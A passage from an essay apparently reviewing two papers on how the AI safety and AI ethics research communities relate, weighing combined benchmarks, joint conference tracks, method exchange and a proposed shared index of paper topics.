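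This argument is plausible, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data don't test it. The data show that the fields share problems, but don't compare the results of confrontation, coexistence and bridging. The researchers also admit that they may undervalue confrontation, because a compromise can make a company look ethical or safe without changing much of what it does. They want a taxonomy of disagreements that would show where bridging has to stop and negotiation begin. A shared index could contribute to this taxonomy by recording which side of a dispute a paper takes, although authors might well object to the labels.

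Roytburg and Miller emphasize shared work more than disagreement. They first propose benchmarks that test safety and ethics together. For example, a model might have to resist attempts to make it break its rules while treating different groups fairly. Developers would then have to address both requirements at once, but a single combined score could hide the trade-off. A model that scored 95 on resistance and 70 on fairness would have the same average, 82.5, as one that scored 80 and 85. Choosing between them requires judging how much each quality matters, which the two communities disagree about, so the benchmark should report the scores separately.

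Their second proposal is for joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings, with reviewers from both fields. Some of these would require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. That rule would increase co-authorship between the fields, but the increase would be poor evidence that the fields had come closer intellectually, since people would have to collaborate to get in. The rule would also suit machine ethics badly, because many philosophers write alone. Mixed review panels seem more promising, because an engineer could criticize a philosopher's paper without the two having to write one together.

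They also suggest exchanging methods. Tools for studying the inside of a model could help ethics researchers audit it for bias, and methods for involving the public in design could help safety researchers decide which human values to aim for.

Neither paper proposes a shared index, but a joint conference would be a good place to introduce one, because authors could choose a few index terms when they submitted papers, as economists do. Roytburg and Miller praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for bringing the fields together, but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Organisers could use the index terms to put a philosopher's paper on moral uncertainty and an engineer's paper on conflicting feedback in the same session, even if they were submitted to different tracks.
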